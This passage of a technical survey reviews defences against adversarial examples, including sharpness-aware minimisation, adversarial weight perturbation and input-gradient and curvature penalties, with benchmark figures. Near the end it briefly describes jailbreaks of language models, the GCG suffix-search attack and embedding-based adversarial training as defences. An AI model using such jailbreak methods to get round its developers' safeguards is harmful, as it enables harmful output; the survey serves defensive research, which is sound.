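For a network with a single output s, the penalty follows from a short calculation. Suppose each weight wᵢ may move by up to Δᵢ. To first order, the output then changes by at most Σ |∂s/∂wᵢ| · Δᵢ. The largest box of allowed weight changes that keeps this sum below a fixed tolerance gives every weight an equal share of the tolerance, so each Δᵢ is inversely proportional to |∂s/∂wᵢ|. The logarithm of the box's volume is a constant minus

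R = Σ log |∂s/∂wᵢ|  (sum over all weights)

and training minimises the ordinary error plus a multiple of R. Because of the logarithm, lowering a derivative from 0.01 to 0.001 helps as much as lowering one from 1 to 0.1. The method therefore tends to make some weights and units irrelevant. In a test on stock market prediction, it did better than weight decay.

Rescaling the weights can lower this penalty without changing the function the network computes. In the two-input network from the first section, the product of the six weight derivatives is 0.0276. Doubling the four first-layer weights and halving the two output weights reduces the product to 0.0069, which makes the box four times as large. Repeating the rescaling can make R arbitrarily low. Dinh and colleagues' objection to measuring flatness by volume therefore applies to this penalty too.

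Newer flatness penalties can have similar flaws. Opazo tested one based on relative sharpness and found that two networks that initially computed the same function could make different predictions after a single training step.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the explicit penalty with a search for bad weights nearby. SAM minimises

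max L(θ + v)  over all weight changes v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ

where L is the average loss over a batch of training images and ρ sets how far away the search may look. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so each update consists of two steps:

v = ρ · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇L(θ)

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ + v)

The first step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The second step computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights, with learning rate η. The first step is the same as a one-step attack with a Euclidean budget, except that it changes the weights instead of the pixels.

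For small ρ, the largest loss within reach is about

L(θ) + ρ · ‖g‖

so SAM fits the template from the first section, with the norm of the weight gradient as R and ρ as λ. The update agrees with this. If H is the matrix of second derivatives, the gradient at θ + v is approximately g + ρ · Hg/‖g‖, and the second term is exactly the derivative of ρ‖g‖. SAM thus penalises the gradient norm without ever computing H.

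In the two-input network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the six weights has length 0.643. With ρ = 0.1, the formula gives a loss increase of 0.064, and the actual increase after SAM's first step is 0.067.

SAM penalises the gradient of the average loss, in which the gradients from different images can cancel. If the three examples in Opazo's counterexample are all in one batch, SAM's first-order penalty is zero, and only the effect of curvature, which is proportional to ρ², remains. SAM therefore controls an attacker's influence on a single image only indirectly.

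Foret and colleagues reported that SAM improved accuracy on several image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When some training labels were wrong, SAM did about as well as methods designed for that problem.

### A toy model of robust features

Zhang and colleagues, who compared SAM with adversarial training in 2024, used a simple model to explain why SAM might help against adversarial inputs. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1. The first input, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other n inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is a small positive number.

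An attacker limited to small perturbations cannot change the sign of x₁, so Zhang and colleagues call it a robust feature. Each of the other inputs is only weakly predictive of the label. Together they can be very informative, but the attacker can shift all of them towards the wrong label at once.

A linear classifier has to decide how much to rely on x₁. If every other input has weight 1, the weight on x₁ that gives the best accuracy is

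ordinary training: w₁ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2η)

adversarial training: w₁ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2(η − ε))

The second formula differs because an attack with maximum-norm budget ε reduces the mean of each weak clue from η to η − ε. With p = 0.9, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles w₁ from 11 to 22.

Zhang and colleagues prove that SAM also increases w₁. They estimate the relative increase at ⅔r², where r is the largest allowed change to the weight. They conclude that SAM, like adversarial training, favours robust features, but needs a much larger perturbation for the same effect.

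The direction of this result seems sound, but the estimate is too high. The proof in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), an earlier workshop version of the work, omits a factor of 1/(2n) from the exponent of the Gaussian density. With that factor restored, the relative increase is about r²/(3n). For n = 100 and the values above, allowing w₁ to change by as much as 1 raises the best value of w₁ only from 10.99 to 11.02. The proof also perturbs only w₁, whereas SAM perturbs all the weights. The model therefore explains why SAM could help, but gives no reason to expect a large benefit.

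### SAM under attack

The measured benefit was larger than expected from the toy model. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on unaltered images, some with SAM and others with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary training procedure, and attacked them with AutoAttack at a Euclidean budget of 32/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean → robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, clean → robust accuracy (%) |
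|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 → 31.7 | 76.5 → 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 → 43.6 | 77.7 → 19.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 → 51.8 | 78.7 → 25.4 |
| Adversarial, maximum norm, 8/255 | 84.5 → 79.5 | 58.3 → 52.4 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean norm, 128/255 | 89.2 → 84.8 | 64.2 → 57.5 |

SAM gained 20 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, with no loss of clean accuracy. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains, because they were measured with AutoAttack, which includes the DLR loss and the gradient-free Square attack. The paper's opening comparison shows a larger gain on CIFAR-100, from 3.4% to 25.4%, because its baseline is Adam, which produced less robust networks than SGD.

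However, the attack budget was only a quarter of the usual 128/255. The adversarially trained networks in the table were trained against attacks at least four times as strong as those used in the test, which lowered their clean accuracy. Lighter adversarial training is a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-100, training at a maximum-norm budget of 1/255 gave 72.1% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy, while training at a Euclidean budget of 16/255 gave 74.3% and 57.9%. Lighter adversarial training can therefore more than double the robust accuracy of SAM, with clean accuracy 4.4 points lower.

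SAM needs two gradient computations per update, compared with eleven for adversarial training with ten PGD steps. Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM only when clean accuracy has priority, which is a reasonable reading of their results.

There seem to be no published AutoAttack results for SAM alone at the standard budgets. Wei and colleagues came closest, with ten-step PGD in the maximum norm. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

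| Training | Budget 1/255 (%) | Budget 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 56.1 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 81.5 | 78.4 |

Doubling the budget reduced SAM's advantage over SGD from 16.5 points to 6.7. Every change within 2/255 is also within the standard budget of 8/255, so this SAM network's robust accuracy at the standard budget is at most 15.6% and probably close to zero. SAM appears to move the boundaries between labels slightly further from the images, which helps only against very small changes.

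The size of the gain also depends on the network. SAM added 11.9 points of accuracy under AutoAttack on Zhang and colleagues' main architecture, but only 2.4 on a wider one and 2.9 on a vision transformer, apparently at the same setting (ρ = 0.1). On Tiny ImageNet, SAM raised robust accuracy from 2.5% to about 10%, while adversarial training in the Euclidean norm reached 32.8%.

Results are mixed on other kinds of input change, where a penalty on the weights might have an advantage. Under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 1.8% with SGD, 4.7% with light adversarial training at 1/255, and 5.4% with SAM. SAM was slightly ahead, but accuracy this low is of little practical use. On images with damage such as fog or snow, plain SAM did slightly worse than SGD.

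Zhang and colleagues also tested text, where an attacker replaces words and a pixel budget has no obvious equivalent. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and attacked it with two search methods, PSO and IGA. They compared SAM with ordinary training and with training on data that included adversarial examples from one attack. The table shows each attack's success rate, so lower is better.

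| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PSO success (%) | IGA success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| SAM | 84.6 | 17.1 | 74.5 |
| With PSO examples | 83.8 | 16.9 | 86.8 |
| With IGA examples | 84.0 | 22.1 | 71.7 |

Training on examples from one attack helped against that attack but little or not at all against the other. SAM helped against both and came within three points of the specialised training each time. These results are better evidence of a general benefit than the image results, but they come from one small model and one dataset, and IGA still succeeded on three quarters of the reviews.

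### Robust overfitting

Weight perturbation is more established in adversarial training, where it addresses an unusual form of overfitting. Ordinary image classifiers generally keep improving on new images, or at least get no worse, when training continues for a long time. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained networks become worse at resisting attacks on new images while still getting better at resisting attacks on their training images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

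Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets and under both common norms. On ImageNet, at a maximum-norm budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the overfitting.

The simplest remedy was early stopping, which means using the version of the network that performed best during training. With it, the original PGD method performed as well as TRADES, a newer method that penalises differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images, so much of the apparent progress since PGD had come from stopping at the right time. Rice and colleagues found that penalising the weights or changing the training images gave no clear improvement over early stopping, except when they added unlabelled images.

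### Adversarial Weight Perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, linked robust overfitting to how flat the loss is as the weights change. After 200 epochs, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 84% of training images under attack but only 43% of test images. As this gap grew during training, the loss on attacked images became more sensitive to changes in the weights. Earlier studies had missed the connection because they attacked the original network once and reused those adversarial examples after changing the weights. Wu and colleagues generated new examples for every setting of the weights.

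Their method, Adversarial Weight Perturbation (AWP), looks for the worst changes to the images and the weights together. It minimises

max over v of the average over images of [ max over δ of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

Each image may have its own change δ, within the usual budget, but the whole batch shares one weight change v. In each layer, the size of v may be at most a fraction γ of the size of the weights. Because this limit is relative, shifting scale from one layer to another does not weaken the perturbation.

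Each update has three stages:

1. Ten-step PGD generates adversarial examples for the current network.
2. One gradient step changes the weights to raise the loss on those examples, up to the limit set by γ.
3. The gradient at the changed weights updates the original weights, as in SAM.

AWP is therefore SAM applied to adversarial examples. It adds only about 8% to the training time, because most of the computation goes into PGD. Using more steps to find the weight perturbation v brought almost no further gain.

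The table shows AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for five kinds of adversarial training. MART gives extra weight to misclassified images, pre-training starts from a network trained on other data, and RST uses additional unlabelled images.

| Training | Clean accuracy, without → with AWP (%) | AutoAttack, without → with AWP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.1 → 85.6 | 52.6 → 54.0 |
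| TRADES | 84.7 → 85.4 | 53.1 → 56.2 |
| MART | 84.2 → 84.4 | 51.1 → 54.2 |
| Pre-training | 87.9 → 88.3 | 54.9 → 57.4 |
| RST | 89.7 → 88.3 | 59.5 → 60.1 |

AWP gains 0.5 to 3.1 points, usually with little effect on clean accuracy. These gains are modest but more credible than those claimed for most defences in earlier sections, because AWP adds to a defence that already works and the improvement is visible under AutoAttack. In 2020 the AWP networks ranked first on AutoAttack's leaderboard, both with and without additional data. The leading RobustBench entry in Bunzel's 2026 figures scores about 15 points higher than the best AWP network.

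The direction of the weight change was essential. Wu and colleagues also tried random noise on the weights, discussed earlier as a penalty in its own right, but it helped little. It flattened the loss only when it was at least 60% as large as the weights, and noise that large disrupted training and lowered robust accuracy. AWP achieved similar flatness with changes 0.5% as large as the weights.

AWP's benefit looks much larger without early stopping. Under 20-step PGD, the final network kept 54.7% accuracy with AWP and 44.4% without it. At the best moment in each training run, the figures were 55.4% and 52.8%. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found the same pattern with AutoAttack on 1,000 test images:

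| Training | End of training (%) | With early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 37.2 | 45.4 |
| With AWP | 45.7 | 46.4 |

In this experiment, AWP added 8.5 points at the end of training but only one point when both methods stopped early. Most of its benefit therefore comes from preventing robust overfitting, which a designer can also do by saving the best network during training.

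### Which loss has to be flat

Stutz and colleagues wanted a measure of flatness to compare across networks. They changed the weights of each layer at random, by up to half the layer's size, attacked the changed network with PGD, and recorded how much the loss on adversarial examples (the robust loss) rose. Because the changes are relative to each layer's size, rescaling does not affect the measure. The largest second derivative, a common measure of sharpness, went from 1,990 to either 505 or 7,936 when they rescaled one network without changing its robustness.

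Across many training methods and settings, networks with a flatter robust loss also had a lower robust loss on test images, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was only 0.27 for flatness of the ordinary loss on clean images. This weakens the case that SAM's kind of flatness should protect against attacks, since SAM flattens the clean loss. However, nearly all the networks in the study were trained adversarially, so the low correlation does not rule out a benefit for networks trained without adversarial examples.

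The high correlation does not establish that flatness causes robustness either, because the robust loss and its flatness both depend on how confident the network is in its mistakes. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less confident, cut the average rise in loss from 1.21 to 0.65 but raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 37.2% to 38.8%. Entropy-SGD, a training method designed to find flat regions, had the smallest rise in the main comparison, 0.28. Its accuracy was 41.4%, lower than AWP's 45.7%, even though AWP had a larger rise of 0.35.

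The worst-case version of the measure, which uses the most harmful weight change instead of random ones, had a weaker correlation of 0.54. AWP trains against that kind of change, but label noise, which replaces some training labels at random, gave a lower worst-case value than AWP did. Wu and colleagues had themselves warned that flatness is not enough. In their comparison, the network with the flattest robust loss was not the most robust, because its training had stopped early, before it had learned to resist attacks on many of its training images.

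*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives an example of flatness in the wrong loss. To save time, some designers replace PGD in adversarial training with a single FGSM step. Training may then go well for many epochs until robustness suddenly disappears, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In one of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch, although the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training.

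Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of earlier weights. The average changes slowly and stayed robust during the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, generating new attacks at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level along the whole path, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy.

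This training loss was flat on that path because the network had learned to mask gradients from weak attacks, so a penalty on the loss's sharpness would have been close to zero. At one point, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD still broke the network. Such a penalty can therefore be only as reliable as the attack used in the training loss. AWP guards against gradient masking by using ten-step PGD, but SAM on clean images has no such safeguard.

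Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops too far. It does not penalise sharpness. Pan combined the resets with a fast training method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the resets, none of the four runs collapsed, and the networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The resets did not work for plain FGSM training, because there the running average eventually drifts as well.

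### Corrupted weights

For some designers, the main goal is to make a network less sensitive to weight changes. Murray and Edwards wanted this because analog chips have inaccurate weights. Others want to protect networks from attackers who damage them by flipping bits in a computer's memory. In both cases the weights change while the input stays the same, so a penalty on weight sensitivity addresses the problem directly.

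In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), Tsai and colleagues bounded how much the correct label's lead over other labels can shrink when every weight may change by a small amount, and used the bound to design a training loss. In *Network Insensitivity to Parameter Noise via Adversarial Regularization* (2022), Büchel and colleagues attacked the weights during training and penalised the difference between the network's outputs before and after the attack. This method resembles TRADES, but it alters the weights instead of the images.

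In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared SAM with training under random weight noise. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 and then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the largest weight in each filter (a group of weights that computes one channel). The columns show accuracy at increasing levels of this noise.

| Training | No noise (%) | 0.02 (%) | 0.05 (%) | 0.07 (%) |
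|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 79.3 | 77.2 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.9 |
| Random noise, level 0.05 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| Random noise, level 0.08 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |

SAM worked best against weak corruption, while random weight noise worked best against strong corruption. The same pattern appeared in simulations of two kinds of analog memory. SAM scored 80.3% on the more accurate kind, against 79.0% for random noise, and 68.4% on the less accurate kind, against 74.0%. Random weight noise is therefore useful when the threat is random, even though it helped adversarial training only a little in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

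Jacobson and colleagues found that training noise stronger than the noise expected in use worked better at every level they tested. Designers had usually matched the two. The stronger noise made the network fit its training images less well but generalise better to new ones.

SAM's ρ cannot be raised as freely. At ρ = 0.8, accuracy fell to 72.3% without corruption and to 19.0% at noise level 0.07. Jacobson and colleagues traced this to the second step of SAM's update. Early in training, large perturbations move the network into regions so flat that the gradient nearly vanishes, and learning stalls before the loss is low. When they started ρ at zero and raised it gradually, SAM's best accuracy at noise level 0.07 rose from 53.6% to 60.2%. They did not test adversarial inputs. However, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks became more robust as ρ grew to 0.5, the largest value they tried,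 so the same problem may limit SAM as a defence. Raising ρ gradually might allow larger values without the loss of accuracy.

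## Penalties on sensitivity to the input itself

Penalties on hidden units or weights affect the attacker's gradient only indirectly. A designer can instead penalise the derivative with respect to the input, which is the one the attacker follows. This direct penalty is a control for the indirect ones. There would be little reason to expect more from them if it failed against strong attacks. If it succeeds, a general flaw in smoothness penalties can't explain the weak results of the indirect ones.

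### Loss gradients and Jacobians

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a training method from the early 1990s called double backpropagation as a defence. Training minimises

L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL‖₂²

Backpropagation has to run through the gradient itself, which slightly more than doubled the training time per batch.

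On three sets of small images, the penalised networks did well against FGSM examples generated from other networks. At large budgets they generally beat networks trained on FGSM examples, but they seemed vulnerable to examples generated from the penalised networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez had chosen λ by accuracy on transferred examples, which may have contributed to this result. They did not report robust accuracy within a fixed budget for iterative attacks, because the altered images often resembled the attacker's target. In a study with 11 people, participants identified 16.4% of the altered MNIST digits as the target digit when the attack was on a penalised network, and 2.0% when it was on an ordinary one.

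An alternative is to penalise the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel, as Jakubovitz and Giryes did in 2018. The chain rule connects the two penalties:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

Here p lists the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The length of p − y is at most √2, so a small Jacobian guarantees a small loss gradient. The reverse is not true, because p − y is close to zero when the network is confident and correct.

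Multiplying the output weights of the two-input network from the first section by 100 reduces the length of its loss gradient from 2.25 to about 0.000001. The gradient of its score grows from 5 to 500, so a Jacobian penalty would rise. Dividing the output weights by 100 instead lowers the Jacobian penalty, although it also raises the ordinary loss, which is lower when the network is confident in the correct label. Neither change makes the network more robust, because the boundary is 0.04 away in all three versions. The distance an attacker must move the input depends on the size of the gradient relative to the correct label's lead.

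Input noise penalises a related quantity. If there are two labels and we draw one at random using the network's own probabilities, p and 1 − p, the average squared loss gradient is p(1 − p) · ‖∇ₓs‖², which is what small noise penalises.

### Making the penalty affordable

Computing J exactly takes one backward pass per label, or a thousand for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimated the penalty from a single backward pass. They drew a random direction v of length 1 in the space of the C logits and used the identity

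‖J‖² = C · average over v of ‖∇ₓ(v · z)‖²

where ‖J‖² is the sum of all squared entries and z is the list of logits. If we give the two-input network the logits s/2 and −s/2, the true value is 12.5. A single draw can give anything from 0 to 25, but the average is right. With ten labels, the typical error of one draw is at most about 120% of the true value, and averaging over a batch of 100 images brings it down to about 12%.

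On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference between networks trained with the estimate and with the exact penalty. Training took 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to about twice as long on CIFAR-10. The penalty reduced the size of the MNIST network's Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1 without lowering clean accuracy. It also gave better results than adversarial training against PGD and C&W attacks, but the comparison was weak because the adversarial training used single steps of at most 0.01.

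Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, avoided double backpropagation by measuring how much the loss changes over a short step:

‖∇ₓL‖₂² ≈ ( (L(x + h·d) − L(x)) / h )²

Here d is the gradient scaled to length 1, and h is 0.01. To defend against maximum-norm attacks, they replaced d with the signs of the gradient, scaled to length 1. Training treats d as fixed, so ordinary backpropagation is enough.

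They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with PGD, C&W and two attacks designed to work when local gradients are uninformative, and kept the smallest successful change to each image. The table reports accuracy, converted from their error rates.

| Training | Clean (%) | Budget 2/255 (%) | Budget 8/255 (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
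| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about five points better than the penalty, but at 8/255 its lead is nearly 13 points if the comparison uses the network trained for that budget. Still, the penalty gave substantial robustness in half the time. PGD found the smallest adversarial change for most images, but one of the other attacks found it for a significant share, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated the robustness.

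### A small gradient is not enough

Finlay and Oberman also derived a bound for individual images. Let m be the correct label's lead over its strongest rival, and let ω(ε) be the most by which the lead can fall below its straight-line prediction within distance ε. No change of size ε or less can alter the label if

m − ω(ε) ≥ ε · ‖∇ₓm‖*

A defence therefore needs a large lead, a small gradient and a small ω. Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling, and the resulting upper limit on errors is not guaranteed. In three of their ten comparisons on CIFAR-10, the attacks caused more errors than the estimated limit. For the network with λ = 1 at 8/255, the limit was 55.3% and the attacks reached 58.7%.

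Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated the effect of curvature. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the label changes. If the slope at the image is g and the largest second derivative in any direction is ν, the smallest successful change has length at least

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

assuming that a quadratic describes the loss well. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With c = 0.5, it gives the following distances:

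| Slope g | Curvature ν | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.095 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.100 |

At high curvature, removing the slope entirely hardly helps. Reducing the curvature from 100 to 10 almost triples the distance.

### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fine-tuning on adversarial examples greatly reduced curvature. To test whether this caused the robustness, they trained networks on a curvature penalty without adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds

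R = ‖∇ₓL(x + h·z) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

where z points along the signs of the gradient. If the gradient is the same at both points, the loss is straight between them and R is zero. One direction seemed to be enough because only a few directions had high curvature, and the gradient tended to point towards them.

After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, a large CIFAR-10 network kept 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The CURE network kept 41.1% under 100-step PGD. A gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving 44.5%, so there was no obvious gradient masking.

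Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the largest departure from a straight line anywhere within the budget:

γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇ₓL · δ|  over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

By the triangle inequality, an attack δ can raise the loss L by at most |∇ₓL · δ| + γ, where γ is the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation over the allowed perturbations. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises both terms at the δ where this gap is largest, estimated with a few gradient steps.

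Penalising γ alone also limits the slope of the loss, because the cross-entropy loss is curved even when the logits are linear in the input. With two labels and a linear score, the squared slope of the loss in any direction equals its curvature multiplied by (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of the correct label. So unless the network is confidently wrong, a loss with little curvature must also have a small slope.

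An experiment by Qin and colleagues with weak training attacks supports the idea. Adversarial training with two PGD steps produced a jagged loss surface and 0% accuracy under their strongest attack, while a network trained with two steps of LLR, using only γ, kept 44.5% accuracy. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training.

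On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy was 47.0% with LLR and 39.7% with adversarial training. These figures were measured on 1,000 images without AutoAttack. LLR took 7 hours to train, compared with 36 for adversarial training. At 16/255, accuracy fell to about 6% with both methods, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower than adversarial training's.

CURE and LLR both look beyond the training images themselves. CURE computes a gradient at a shifted image, and LLR searches the whole perturbation budget for an image where the loss is far from linear, which makes LLR close to adversarial training. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes penalising an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network, which requires no search.

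### What AutoAttack left

Croce and Hein re-tested several of these defences with AutoAttack. They also tested Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks (JARN), which are trained so that their input gradients look like natural images. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Reported robust accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 86.3 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| CURE, larger network | 83.1 | 41.4 | 38.5 |
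| CURE, smaller network | 80.4 | 36.3 | 33.7 |
| JARN | 93.8 | 15.5 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |

LLR was the only defence in the study whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. Its original evaluation had already used a strong attack, with 200 steps and 180 restarts. CURE's accuracy fell about as much as that of adversarial training, which is a normal drop for a defence first evaluated with plain PGD.

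Auto-PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss was enough to reduce JARN's accuracy to 2.1%, so the original attack had probably been too weak. Robust networks tend to have gradients that resemble the image, but a designer can give a network such gradients without making it robust.

### Smooth activation functions

LLR's success left open whether a penalty computed only at unaltered images could compete with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came close on ImageNet. They fine-tuned a Swin transformer, a modern image network, on

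0.8 · L + 1.2 · ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255 and pixel values from 0 to 1. Apart from the two weights, this is the first-order estimate of the loss under a maximum-norm attack.

| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 2/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

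The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training for perturbations of 4/255, using about 63% of the computation. Further tests found no sign of gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. The penalised network's accuracy was 63.6% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% under PGD run directly on the penalised network.

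Older gradient penalties had done much worse, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to the activation function. They took one convolutional network and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, two similar functions without a sharp corner. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Activation function | Gradient penalty (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
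| ReLU | 6.8 | 31.6 |
| GELU | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 30.6 | 33.4 |

With ReLU, even clean accuracy fell to 16.9%. A ReLU network's logits are piecewise linear, so the gradient at an image doesn't show whether a neighbouring piece is steeper. The gradient also jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, which makes the penalty hard to minimise. This may be one reason why Lee and Chandrakasan's input-gradient penalty achieved only 12.8% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Finlay and Oberman did better with ReLUs, perhaps because even their short finite step crosses some of the boundaries between pieces. Activation functions also matter in adversarial training, where *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that those with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting.

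In the Swin transformer, the gradient penalty also removed most of the curvature, although it did not target it. The largest second derivative, averaged over the test images, fell from around a million to 0.79, compared with 0.75 after adversarial training. Further along the path of an attack, however, slope and curvature grew faster than in the adversarially trained network. This is consistent with the gap in robust accuracy between the two networks, which widened at larger attack budgets but stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

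The CIFAR-10 results are less convincing because the adversarially trained baseline was poor. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy was 39.6% with the penalty and 42.1% with adversarial training, but the adversarially trained network had only 69.8% clean accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 83.3% clean and 43.2% robust accuracy for another adversarially trained network with 18 layers.

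Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network to align its gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising the size of the gradients. It kept 35.0% accuracy under adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255. When they aligned only the gradients' absolute values, the signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. As with JARN, robustness evidently depends on how the gradients are aligned.

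### A harder comparison for indirect penalties

A direct penalty on sensitivity to the input can withstand AutoAttack, so smoothness penalties do not necessarily mask gradients. The weak results from penalising hidden units and weights are more likely because those penalties leave much of the sensitivity to the input uncontrolled.

The computational argument for indirect penalties has also weakened. Gu and Rigazio penalised each layer because they thought the full derivative required too much computation, but it now requires about as much as SAM. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a network trained with SAM kept 15.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of 2/255. Finlay and Oberman's network with the lighter penalty kept 75.1% against perturbations of the same size, under a stronger set of attacks and with 93.6% clean accuracy. The networks' different architectures are unlikely to explain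 a gap of about 60 points.

A new penalty on hidden units or weights should therefore have to beat both an undefended network and a direct penalty on input sensitivity that uses similar compute. To be fair to the older methods, the comparison should use smooth activation functions, because the corners in ReLU, where its derivative jumps, may also hamper penalties on derivatives inside the network. Indirect penalties are easier to justify when derivatives with respect to the input aren't useful, as with text.

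## Hidden-state perturbation in the training of language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker cannot change a token slightly, only replace it with another, so PGD does not work directly on text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer then adds its output to a running total for that token, called the residual stream. These hidden states are continuous, so training can perturb them with the same gradient steps that PGD takes on pixels.

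Most of this work defends against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful text its developers trained it to refuse. Training on real jailbreaks takes a lot of computation. GCG, a standard attack, searches for a suffix that makes the model comply. R2D2, a defence that trains on GCG suffixes, needs 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to 20 by perturbing the embeddings instead of searching for suffixes.

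### Latent adversarial training

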